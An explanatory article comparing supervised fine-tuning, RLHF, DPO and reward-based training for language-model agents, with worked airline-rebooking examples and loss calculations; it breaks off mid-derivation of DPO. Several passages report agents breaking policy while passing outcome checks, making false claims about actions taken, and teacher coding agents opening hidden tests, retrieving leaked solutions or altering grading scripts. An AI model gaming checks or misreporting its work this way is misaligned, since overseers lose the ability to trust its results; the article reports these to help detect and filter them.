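# Supervised fine-tuning versus RLHF, DPO and reward-based training for language-model agents

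## How an agent's interactions become training data

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by writing commands for software to carry out. A command might be a web search or a request to an airline's booking system. The agent gets the result back as text and uses it to write the next command, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Companies use agents to write code, look things up on the web and deal with customers.

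Developers usually give a model extra training for agent work. They can choose from several methods, which all use similar data, records of agents at work, but use it differently. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce recorded interactions that someone has selected as good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both start from pairs of responses in which a judge has marked the better one. Reinforcement learning on environment rewards has the model attempt tasks itself and strengthens the behavior that earned a high score.

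### One attempt, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight to Friday, but only after confirming that the change fee is under $50. This request is the *instruction*. The agent's first *action* is to call a tool, a function in the airline's software, that looks up the fee. The software returns the fee, $40, which is an *observation*. The agent then rebooks the flight, the software confirms the change, and the agent tells the customer. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with, in this case the booking software and the customer, who may answer questions or change the request partway through.

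At each step, a program assembles the prompt that the model reads. *State2State* (2026), a paper on training agents, reproduces an example from a simulated science lab. The prompt contains the task, the number of steps taken, the most recent actions and observations, the current observation, and a list of available commands. Because it includes only the most recent steps, the model may no longer see the early part of a long task.

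The full record of an attempt is a *trajectory*. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, write it as

$$e = (u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{n-1}, a_n)$$

where $u$ is the instruction, each $a$ an action and each $o$ an observation. The *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability; $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability of a trajectory is then the product of the probabilities of its actions, each conditional on everything before it:

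$$\pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{j-1})$$

Suppose the policy gives probability 0.7 to looking up the fee first, 0.9 to rebooking after the lookup returns "$40", and 0.95 to then reporting the change correctly. The model's share of the attempt's probability is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.60. The observations are left out of this product because the airline's software writes them and training the model cannot change them. The product is also the probability of the whole attempt, unless the software's replies are random, in which case they contribute factors of their own. Every training method works by raising some of these action probabilities and lowering others.

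Song and colleagues count the reasoning that a model writes before a command as part of the action, so a model that learns to copy a trajectory also copies the reasoning in it. The attempt ends with a *reward*, which in their setup is a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for a completed task.

### The environments that recur

Much of the research uses the same few simulated environments, and their names come up constantly.

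- **ALFWorld.** Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, turned a household-robot simulator into a text game with six kinds of chore, such as heating an object and putting it in a given place.
- **WebShop.** This is a mock online store that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, stocked with 1.18 million real products, and the agent searches and clicks until it buys something to fit a written request.
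- **ScienceWorld.** The 30 tasks that Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *ScienceWorld*, simulate in text come from elementary-school science, for instance finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity.
- **τ²-bench.** Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, put the agent on the service desk of a shop, an airline or a phone company, with a written policy to follow and a second language model playing the customer.

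The last of these extends *τ-bench* (2024) by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, which already had the shop and the airline. The phone company is new. The simulated customer there also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, so the agent has to talk the customer through part of the job.

Rewards differ between these environments. ALFWorld's reward is all or nothing, while ScienceWorld gives partial credit for subgoals, such as turning on the stove. WebShop gives a score only at purchase, equal to the share of the customer's conditions that the product meets, scaled down if it is the wrong type of product. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rain, have puffy soles and cost under $90. Those are four conditions, so sneakers that meet all of them except the one about rain score 0.75.

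The tasks in these environments are short. The expert trajectories that Song and colleagues used average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 10.1 in ALFWorld and 14.4 in ScienceWorld. The tasks are also no longer very hard. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with only 7 billion parameters to score 92 out of 100 on ALFWorld. Researchers now use these environments mainly to compare training methods, since a program can score thousands of attempts without human involvement.

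### What changes from single-answer chat

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary preference training for chat as a one-step decision problem, in which the model writes one response to a prompt and the response gets a score. An agent's episode has many steps, and the world changes along the way. The agent also sees only part of that world. An airline's agent, for example, sees only the database records that its lookups return.

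An agent's actions alter what it reads next. If it opens the wrong reservation, every later observation may concern that reservation. The agent's mistakes can therefore lead it into situations that a collection of expert records may not contain, because the experts never got into them. One of the main disputes about supervised fine-tuning for agents is whether this gap ruins imitation on long tasks.

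Success may also be measurable only at the end of an attempt. An attempt with seven sensible actions and one bad one then gets a single low score, which doesn't show which action was bad. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a failed attempt as if it had gone wrong from the start. In practice, agents often go wrong partway through, but most environments return no information about where.

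An agent can also complete a task while breaking its instructions. In τ-bench, a program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final database and checks that the agent's messages contain the required information. Yao and colleagues note that a reward of 1 may be necessary for real success but not sufficient. For example, an agent might process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy forbids, and still leave the database in the correct state.

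Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how often this happens. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench and had a language model check each successful transcript for broken policies, invented facts, false claims about actions taken, and disregard for the user's request. Depending on the model and domain, 27 to 78 percent of the successes contained at least one violation. Removing those cases lowered the success rate on the airline tasks from 60 to 44 percent for GPT-5 and from 40 to 9 percent for Mistral-Large-3.

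The judge in that study was GPT-5 itself. The researchers read all 131 flagged airline cases and confirmed about 94 percent of them, a check that catches false alarms but not violations the judge missed. A bigger reservation is that they count every violation equally, whether the agent misquoted a rule or carried out a forbidden refund.

Some violations are slight. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline transcript in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly canceled a customer's two conflicting bookings and earned a perfect reward. The paper's checking tool flagged the agent for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which the policy prohibits, and for remarking that the itinerary "now makes more sense." It also flagged the agent for not looking up the bookings again afterward. That last requirement came from a plan the checking tool had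 written itself, so it is hard to call skipping it disobedience. Outcome checks clearly miss real violations, but the headline percentages mix serious violations with trivial ones.

### Four attempts at the Friday flight

Suppose there are four recorded attempts to help the customer who wants to fly on Friday if the agent first confirms that the fee is under $50.

- **A** checks the fee, sees $40 and rebooks for Friday.
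- **B** rebooks for Friday without checking.
- **C** checks the fee, sees $40 and refuses anyway.
- **D** checks the fee and books Saturday.

A τ-bench-style database check would give A and B a reward of 1, and C and D a reward of 0. Looking up a fee doesn't change the database, so A and B leave it in the same state.

| Method | Whose attempts it usually uses | What the developer must know about them | What the developer would take from A–D |
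|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on curated interactions | A person's or a stronger model's | That they are good | A alone, as an example to copy |
| SFT with an outcome filter | The model's own, or a stronger model's | Whether the task succeeded | A and B, both as examples to copy |
| RLHF | The model's own | Which of two is better | A over B, A over C, A over D, as lessons for a reward model that will score new attempts |
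| DPO | The model's own or anyone's | Which of two is better | The same pairs, with no separate reward model |
| Reinforcement learning on environment reward | The model's own, freshly made | A score for each | A and B become more likely, C and D less likely |

Attempt B is troublesome because it passes the database check even though the agent ignored its customer's condition. A curator who reads the transcripts will throw it out, but one who relies on the database check will keep it, and the model will learn to copy the agent's mistake. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness if the score depends only on the outcome, because the agent earns nothing extra for checking the fee. Varying the training tasks reduces this weakness. In a task where the fee is $60, rebooking without a check leaves the database wrong and earns 0, so the habit lowers the average score. If every fee in the training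 set happens to be low, the habit goes unpenalized. A developer can also write a reward that deducts points for skipping the lookup, but this requires anticipating the problem.

A preference pair can directly record that A is better than B, but whether that pair is included depends on who makes the pairs. Song and colleagues built theirs from environment rewards and discarded any pair in which both attempts completed the task. That rule would exclude the pair of A and B, which is the only one that isolates the fee check. Human judges would keep it, but they would also have to decide harder cases, such as whether B (right flight, condition ignored) is better or worse than C (condition respected, no flight), and they might well disagree.

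Plain SFT does not use attempts C and D, because it trains the model only on examples to imitate. An editor could still replace the refusal in C with a rebooking, which would make C a second good example.

### Where the trajectories come from, and what is known about them

The methods in the table differ in who produced the trajectories and what the developer knows about them. The developer may know that the trajectories are good, which of two is better, or what score each one received.

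Trajectories can come from people. For WebShop, 13 trained workers recorded more than 1,600 shopping sessions. Trajectories can also come from ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues hand-coded 30 solvers that produce a correct trajectory for every variation of every ScienceWorld task. Most large collections now rely on stronger language models. According to *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (2025), datasets usually combine curated demonstrations with filtered trajectories from large models. The datasets listed in the survey range from 1,344 to 142,507 trajectories.

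Turning such records into a usable dataset takes more clerical work than collecting questions and answers does. Projects log actions in different formats, so *Agent Data Protocol* (2025) proposes a common one that divides actions into tool calls, code and messages, and observations into text and web pages. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model, reports checking that every tool call has its matching observation and that the attempt ends properly. It also reports that mismatched tool formats substantially degrade the finished agent. In one of its collections, 15,748 of 22,309 trajectories passed an automatic check of success. A developer therefore has to decide whether to discard the other 6,561 or use them with a method that can learn from failures.

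The remaining source is the model in training, whose own attempts researchers call *on-policy data*. If attempts A to D came from this model, then B, C and D show errors it needs to correct, whereas a larger model's attempts show errors that the model in training may never make. On-policy data becomes outdated as the model changes with each round of training, and collecting it requires an environment that can run repeatedly. A company can rerun a simulated booking system as often as it likes, but not its interactions with real customers.

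People often treat where the data comes from and how the model is trained on it as a single question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, summarize the common view that SFT trains on pairs of prompts and responses from experts, while reinforcement learning uses a reward to update a model from its own generations. This fairly describes typical practice, but other combinations exist. In rejection sampling, a model attempts many tasks, a program keeps the successes, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them, so the training is supervised but uses the model's own data. Song and colleagues list this method as one that explores but doesn't use reward, which is a little odd, since the reward is used to select the successes. Their own method is another combination. It pairs an expert's success with the model's failure on the same task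 and trains the model to prefer the success.

When reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts beats fine-tuning on a teacher's records, the gain may come from the reward or from the data being the model's own. Separating the two requires a comparison that holds one of them fixed.

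## The case for supervised fine-tuning on curated interactions

Some tasks are easier to do well than to score. A program can score a game of Go by checking who won, but nobody has a good formula for "driving safe and well," an example given in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023). Recording a careful driver is easier. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, groups conversation with driving. The case for supervised fine-tuning starts from the claim that much agent work is also easier to demonstrate than to score. An experienced airline clerk can show how to deal with an upset customer who wants an exception to the rules, but it would be very hard to write a program that grades every possible way of dealing with that customer.

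The environment often provides no usable score. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a web form that appears to go through without any indication of whether the agent filled in each field correctly. They describe imitation as a workaround and want to move beyond it, but they also call it straightforward and efficient to train, and say most language agents at the time learned this way.

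A bad reward can also be worse than none, because a model trained to maximize a score may raise it in ways the designer didn't want. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, uses this problem to introduce imitation. If an airline adds a reward for looking up the change fee before rebooking, for example, the agent may learn to look up the fee and ignore it. A recorded interaction contains the lookup, the fee and the decision that followed from it, so the airline doesn't have to assign a reward to each.

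### Building the dataset

A developer first needs tasks. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took most of its tasks from the training sets of existing environments such as ALFWorld and WebShop. Where none existed, it used GPT-4 to invent tasks, each with a reference solution and a script to check the result. Developers now put more work into variety. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project on web-browsing agents, gave a language model a summary of a website and a type of user, such as a student or a busy professional, and asked for a plausible task. A tracker counted how often each kind of task came up. *Fara-1.5* also kept some vague requests because real users make them.

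Next, someone has to carry out the tasks well. People can do it, but *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI research assistants, calls this labor-intensive, costly and hard to scale. A stronger language model, the teacher, therefore usually does the tasks, and a weaker model, the student, learns from its records. Awadallah and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the teacher and barred it from jumping straight to a results page by composing a complicated web address, because a smaller model would struggle to copy the trick and would never learn to use the site's menus. Shi and colleagues note that a single teacher also passes on its biases. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report from MiniMax on its open models, describes rotating among several teachers.

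Human experts still have a role, though they now spend less of their time on demonstrations. MiniMax engineers noticed that early models overused stock gradient backgrounds when building web pages. They added design guidelines to the teacher's prompt, collected the improved pages, and removed parts of the guidelines before training the student. The student therefore learned to follow those parts without seeing them in its prompt. Taste in web design is one example of a quality that is easier to demonstrate than to score.

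The developer then checks the results. Zeng and colleagues kept only trajectories with a perfect reward, except on one difficult web task, where they accepted a reward of two thirds. This left 1,866 trajectories from 35,341 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered set scored 1.96 on their index for the training tasks, compared with 1.34 when trained on the unfiltered set. On tasks outside the training set, the scores were 0.65 and 0.47. For office work that no program can grade, MiniMax collected several candidates for each task, compared them in pairs, and applied a written rubric to the winners. It also removed trajectories with invented data or references.

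Editing a trajectory is riskier than discarding it, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, worked with 6,196 recorded searches that contained many dead ends. They had GPT-5.4 mark which steps supplied facts that later steps used, then deleted the steps whose results were never used. A model trained on the edited records averaged 50.0 percent on four question-answering tests, against 48.4 percent for one trained on the originals. It also used about 30 percent fewer tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

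When the researchers instead asked a language model to delete whatever looked redundant, the student's accuracy fell to 44.3 percent, slightly below its score before any fine-tuning. Some of the deleted steps had contained facts that later steps cited, so the student learned to cite sources it had not seen. The tests had about 1,100 questions, so a gain of 1.7 points could be due to chance, but the damage from careless deletion is harder to attribute to chance.

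### The loss, worked through

Training software treats a trajectory as one long string of tokens, $z_1, \ldots, z_N$. It gives each token a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if the model is supposed to learn to write that token and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this *loss* as small as possible, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{i-1})$$

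*NeoHorse-1* (2026), a report on training agents, assigns a 1 to the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their arguments, its replies to the user, and the token that ends each response. It assigns a 0 to instructions, tool descriptions, user messages and tool results. That text is still part of the model's input, which is why it appears after the bar in the formula, but the model isn't trained to predict it.

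The probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn products into sums. The loss for a whole trajectory is therefore the sum of the losses for its actions. Take the attempt in which the agent checks the fee for a Friday flight, sees $40 and rebooks, with the probabilities used earlier:

| Part of the trajectory | Mask | Probability $p$ | $-\ln p$ | Added to the loss |
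|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up the fee | 1 | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Software returns "$40" | 0 | 0.05 | 2.996 | 0 |
| Agent rebooks for Friday | 1 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Software confirms | 0 | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0 |
| Agent reports the change | 1 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.513** |

If training raises the three action probabilities to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, the loss falls to 0.177, and the chance that the model makes all three choices rises from 0.60 to 0.84. The loss would reach zero only if the model gave every recorded action a probability of 1.

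Without the mask, the airline's "$40" would add 2.996 to the loss, nearly six times as much as the three actions together. The model would spend much of its training learning to guess fees. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes a worse result, where the model learns to make up tool output instead of waiting for it.

The danger of training on observations may be smaller than it sounds. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained small open models on 50,000 command-line sessions, with and without masking the observations, which made up about 45 percent of the tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line jobs, the masked model with 4 billion parameters solved 4.5 percent on a single try and the unmasked one solved 4.4 percent. With 8 billion parameters, the masked model did somewhat better, solving 9.2 percent compared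 with 7.9 percent.

Masking therefore does no harm if training stops after supervised fine-tuning, but it might if reinforcement learning follows. After reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2 percent without masking and 5.6 percent with it. The 8-billion-parameter model did better without masking only when it had several tries at each task.

### From behavior cloning to the model reports of 2026

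The method is much older than language models. Roboticists call it behavior cloning, and Jiang and colleagues cite Dean Pomerleau's 1991 work, in which a neural network learned to steer a vehicle by copying a human driver.

Until 2023, most developers of language agents relied on prompting: they gave an ordinary model a few worked examples and hoped it would follow them. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) compared this with fine-tuning on 500 successful GPT-4 trajectories. The task was to answer HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, using a Google search tool. Llama-2-7B, a small open model, went from 14.8 percent correct with prompting to 26.2 percent with fine-tuning, and GPT-3.5 went from 31.4 to 39.2 percent. Fine-tuning also cut GPT-3.5's time per attempt from 9.0 seconds to 2.7, because the prompt no longer had to contain examples. When the search tool was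 changed to return nothing half the time, the prompted GPT-3.5 dropped to 20.8 percent and the fine-tuned one only to 33.6, possibly because the GPT-4 trajectories already included failed searches and GPT-4's responses to them.

*AgentTuning* came out in the same month and covered six kinds of task instead of one. Zeng and colleagues found that agent data worked best as about 20 percent of the training mix, with ordinary conversations making up the rest. *AgentBank* (2024) argued that AgentTuning's 1,866 trajectories were too few for small models to become good general agents, and offered more than 50,000 across 16 tasks.

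By 2026, reports on new agent models routinely described a supervised fine-tuning stage. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes an open model for command-line work, reports two rounds, on more than 240 billion and 50 billion tokens, followed by reinforcement learning. MiniMax also calls supervised fine-tuning a starting point for reinforcement learning. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses 30,395 demonstrations of tool use, with the masked loss described above.

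Most developers now agree that an agent should begin by imitating good examples, but they disagree about whether other training should follow. *Fara-1.5* is unusual because Awadallah and colleagues trained its agents with supervised fine-tuning alone. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, completed 72.3 percent of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that covers 136 popular websites.

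### What the developer gains

The main attraction is that developers can partly avoid designing a reward. Zeng and colleagues still chose their trajectories by reward, and Awadallah and colleagues accepted attempts on live websites only if an automatic grader gave them at least 0.8, so both teams needed a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. But a filter's task is easier than a reward's, because the filter is applied once to a fixed set of records, a person can reread the doubtful cases, and the student has no chance to search for loopholes in it.

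However, the teacher may find those loopholes. *IQuest-Q1* describes coding agents that retrieved leaked solutions, opened hidden tests or changed the scripts that graded them. Filtering only by final grade would keep these attempts as examples of good work, so the developers also audited the commands in each trajectory and excluded those with confirmed cheating.

Supervised fine-tuning needs no running environment because it trains on recorded interactions. This matters most where mistakes are serious. While collecting data on live websites, Awadallah and colleagues used a separate program to stop any attempt that was heading toward making a real purchase, creating an account or sending a message. They could then train any number of models on the records without visiting those sites again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that most real environments lack a reliable simulator or a standard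 way to reset them. A company in that position may have only logs of its clerks at work, which supervised fine-tuning can use directly.

The model also doesn't have to discover good behavior by trial and error. Before any fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model in *Don't Mask the Environment* solved 1.2 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks on a single try. If it had to learn such tasks from its own successes, about 99 of every 100 attempts would give it no success to learn from, whereas a demonstration gives it a complete solution.

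*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the roboticist Sergey Levine's view that pure imitation is ordinary supervised learning, which is stable and well studied. In supervised fine-tuning, the training data stays the same throughout, whereas in reinforcement learning it changes whenever the model does. Developers can also measure progress without running the agent. The *IQuest-Q1* team set aside records of competent agents and, during an earlier training phase, checked how well the model predicted them. This check can supplement real tests but can't replace them, because a model can predict an expert's next command well and still fail when it works alone.

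Finally, people can read the data and correct it. IQuest-Q1 once made 35 tool-call errors in one long task, using wrong names and parameters for unfamiliar tools. An agent built on the model traced the problem to the training data, which mostly used one format for tool calls and included some calls that didn't match the tool's definition. Human experts reviewed the diagnosis and approved a new training run on cleaned and more varied data.

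Records can also remain useful after the model they were made for is replaced. *What Broke & Why* notes that a teacher's trajectories are valid for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but not for reinforcement-learning methods that assume the model being trained generated the attempts.

### Keeping attempt A and dropping attempt B

Attempts A and B both put the customer on the Friday flight and pass a check of the outcome, but the agent in A first confirmed that the fee was under $50, and the agent in B did not. A check for efficiency might even favor B because it has one fewer step.

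Suppose that a dataset contains 90 attempts like A and 10 like B, and that the model chooses only between looking up the fee first, with probability $p$, and rebooking at once. Its average loss on that choice is

$$-\big(0.9 \ln p + 0.1 \ln(1-p)\big)$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.9$. A model that fits the data perfectly will therefore skip the check in about one conversation out of ten. If the curator removes the ten bad records, the best value of $p$ becomes 1.

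The curator can find those records by reading them or by applying a simple rule that every rebooking must follow a fee lookup. Awadallah and colleagues automated a check of this kind. One of their three verifiers checks whether the agent consulted the user when it should have at *critical points*, meaning steps that the agent can't undo, such as a payment. The other two judge correctness and efficiency, and a trajectory has to pass all three. A critical-point verifier could reasonably reject B, because the customer authorized the change only on a condition that the agent never checked.

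An editor could also repair B by inserting the missing lookup, but would need to get the real fee from the booking software. Otherwise the record would contain a made-up observation.

Even with B removed, the dataset also needs cases in which the fee is $60 and the agent goes back to the customer. If every fee in the remaining records is below $50, every lookup is followed by a rebooking, and the model may learn to rebook whatever the fee is. Awadallah and colleagues planned for such contrasts by asking three yes-or-no questions about each request: whether the user had given permission for the final step, whether the request included all the details of the task, and whether it included the necessary personal information. They wrote down the right behavior for each of the eight combinations of answers. For instance, an agent that has permission to book a flight but no passenger details should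 ask for the details and then submit the booking.

They also used demonstrations to change how the models handle irreversible steps. Their earlier model, Fara-7B, learned to stop before any such step, whereas the new models learned to ask for approval and then complete it.

### The limits that its defenders accept

The loss has no term for bad actions. At each choice, training raises the score of the recorded action and lowers the score of every alternative in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the model gives 0.7 to looking up the fee, 0.2 to rebooking at once, and 0.1 to asking the customer which booking to change. Rebooking at once breaks the customer's condition and asking is harmless, but training on attempt A lowers the scores of both, and the data doesn't record the difference.

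Developers have found indirect ways to use failed attempts, which plain imitation leaves out. *Motif 3* (2026), another model report, describes training a preliminary model to find the decisions where failed attempts tend to go wrong, then using those decisions to build examples for the final model.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues go further, because they think an agent needs to see the results of actions that an expert would not take. At each step of an expert's record, they have the model propose other actions, then carry these out and record what the environment returns. The model then learns to predict those results, or to explain why the expert's action was better. Their method needs no reward, but it again requires a live environment. Researchers disagree about whether imitation needs such help on long tasks.

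Imitation also copies flaws. The training data for *FaithEyes* (2026), a system that answers questions about images by writing code to process them, included trajectories with a deliberately wrong tool call followed by a correct one. A model trained on the full trajectories would have learned to make the mistake before fixing it. The developers masked the wrong call and trained only on the response that followed, so the model learned to recover from the error without learning to make it, but this method works only for flaws that someone has noticed.

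The quality of the teacher also limits supervised fine-tuning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* states that pure imitation cannot do better than the demonstrations. The early results are consistent with this. In *FireAct*, the best model fine-tuned only on GPT-4's search trajectories scored 39.2 percent, while GPT-4 scored 42.0 percent using the same method. The GPT-5.4 teacher for *Fara-1.5* completed 83 percent of Online-Mind2Web, about 11 points more than its best student.

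As a strict rule, though, this is too strong when a curator selects which of the teacher's attempts the student learns from. If a teacher checks the fee in 60 percent of its attempts and the curator keeps only those, the student can learn to check nearly every time. Curation can make a student more consistent than its teacher at things the teacher sometimes does well, but it gives no comparable reason to expect a strategy that appears in none of the records. This limit matters most to a developer whose model is already the strongest available, because any better examples must come from people or from the model's own best attempts.

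## The case for learning from preferences: RLHF and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning needs a person or a stronger model that can do the task well, while preference training needs only a judge who can say which of two attempts is better. An airline supervisor may be unable to write the ideal reply to a furious customer but can still pick the better of two replies. If judges can recognize better work than they could produce, a model trained on their choices could in principle outdo them.

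Preference training also uses failed attempts, which imitation discards. For example, an agent might check the change fee before rebooking a flight in attempt A, but rebook without checking in attempt B. Pairing the two attempts and labeling A as the better one marks skipping the check as a mistake.

### From comparisons to a reward

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on human choices. One of its tasks was to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone. The model wrote four continuations of each passage, and a paid labeler picked the best. In early trials the researchers had asked for numerical scores, but people found it hard to score consistently.

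The next step turns these choices into scores, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula from 1952. Let $x$ be the task, $y_w$ the response that the judge preferred, $y_l$ the other response, and $r$ a score. The formula gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that judges will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because only the difference between the scores matters.

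The *reward model* that produces the scores is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the judges' choices as probable as possible by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs. Ziegler and colleagues used a four-option version of this formula.

Finally, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Without a restraint, the policy would drift toward odd text that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy as it was before this training:

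$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that is ten times as likely as under the reference model loses about 0.23 points of reward. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it preserves some variety. In the style tasks it also kept the text coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only style.

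The average of that log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. RLHF therefore maximizes the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For an agent, the response $y$ is a whole trajectory. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues prove in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (2024) that the divergence between two policies over whole trajectories equals the expected sum of their divergences at each turn. If an agent drifts slightly from the reference model at each of 40 steps, the total penalty is therefore roughly 40 times the penalty for one such step.

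For the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for positive tone and 86 percent for vivid description. Summarization needed 60,000 comparisons, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones people had written, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and that the models had learned to pass that test.

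### From GPT-2 to agents that search the web

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) applied the method to something close to a modern agent, a model that answered questions by typing commands into a text-only web browser. The model first imitated about 6,000 human demonstrations. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of its answers, and these comparisons were used to train a reward model. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that the reward model scored highest. Judges preferred these answers to the demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time, which directly supports the claim that a model can outdo its demonstrators by learning from preferences. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model gave a smaller improvement than picking the best of 64.

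InstructGPT (2022), also from OpenAI, made the three-stage recipe standard: supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In the same year, DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. Some raters chose between Sparrow's responses, and others tried to trick it into breaking one of 23 written rules, such as not pretending to be human. A separate reward model learned to detect broken rules. After training, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule still succeeded 8 percent of the time.

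All three systems started from a model that could already do the task passably, and InstructGPT and WebGPT used imitation to train that model. RLHF has therefore been used more often in addition to supervised fine-tuning than as an alternative to it.

### Judging a long attempt

The case for learning from preferences depends on judges who can tell which attempt is better, but people disagree even about short texts. When Ziegler and his coauthors each picked the best of four short continuations or summaries, they agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They agreed with their paid labelers only 38 percent of the time when judging positive tone and 46 percent of the time on one set of summaries.

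An agent's trajectory is much harder to judge because it may contain dozens of commands and pages of software output, and the crucial mistake may be one wrong reservation number. WebGPT avoided most of this difficulty by showing judges the final answer and the passages it quoted instead of the browsing that led to them. That works for research questions but would not work for the Friday flight, where A and B end with the same booking and differ only in a step along the way.

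Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, describe the same problem in software development, where people increasingly ask for a program in plain language and cannot check the result. They broke the request into small decisions and had the user choose among or rank options for each. In tests with simulated users, the resulting website plans met 67 percent of the user's actual requirements, compared with 48 percent when a coding agent based on the same model, GPT-5, wrote the plan without asking any questions. This supports the idea that people find choosing easier than specifying. But the users were choosing between small options before any work began, which is quite different from comparing two finished attempts of 50 steps each.

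A developer could instead ask for a judgment at every turn. Shani and colleagues call this a naive adaptation of single-turn RLHF, because an agent has to plan ahead. At the first turn of the Friday flight, "Your flight is now booked" looks more helpful than "Let me check the fee," and a judge who sees nothing else may well reward attempt B. Shani and colleagues instead have the judge compare two complete conversations. *InterMT* (2025), which concerns conversations with images, describes a related danger that a model may score well on individual turns while the conversation as a whole gets worse. It also lists the cost of good multi-turn comparisons as an obstacle.

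*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* argues that the scoring formula is limited because human preferences can be cyclic, and no set of scores can represent a cycle. Suppose judges prefer a quick reply to a thorough one, a thorough one to a friendly one, and a friendly one to a quick one, each two thirds of the time. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three replies the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair.

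For these reasons, or simply because programs are cheaper, much preference training for agents uses no human preferences. A program checks which attempt completed the task and labels that one as better. The agent still learns from failures, but without the benefit of human judgment, and the preference pairs don't reflect anything the program fails to check.

### How DPO removes the reward model

RLHF trains a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it, which can be unstable. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which replaces both steps with a single loss on a fixed set of preference pairs. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) explain the derivation of DPO and then adapt the method to agents.

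It starts from the RLHF objective, the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Consider the policy

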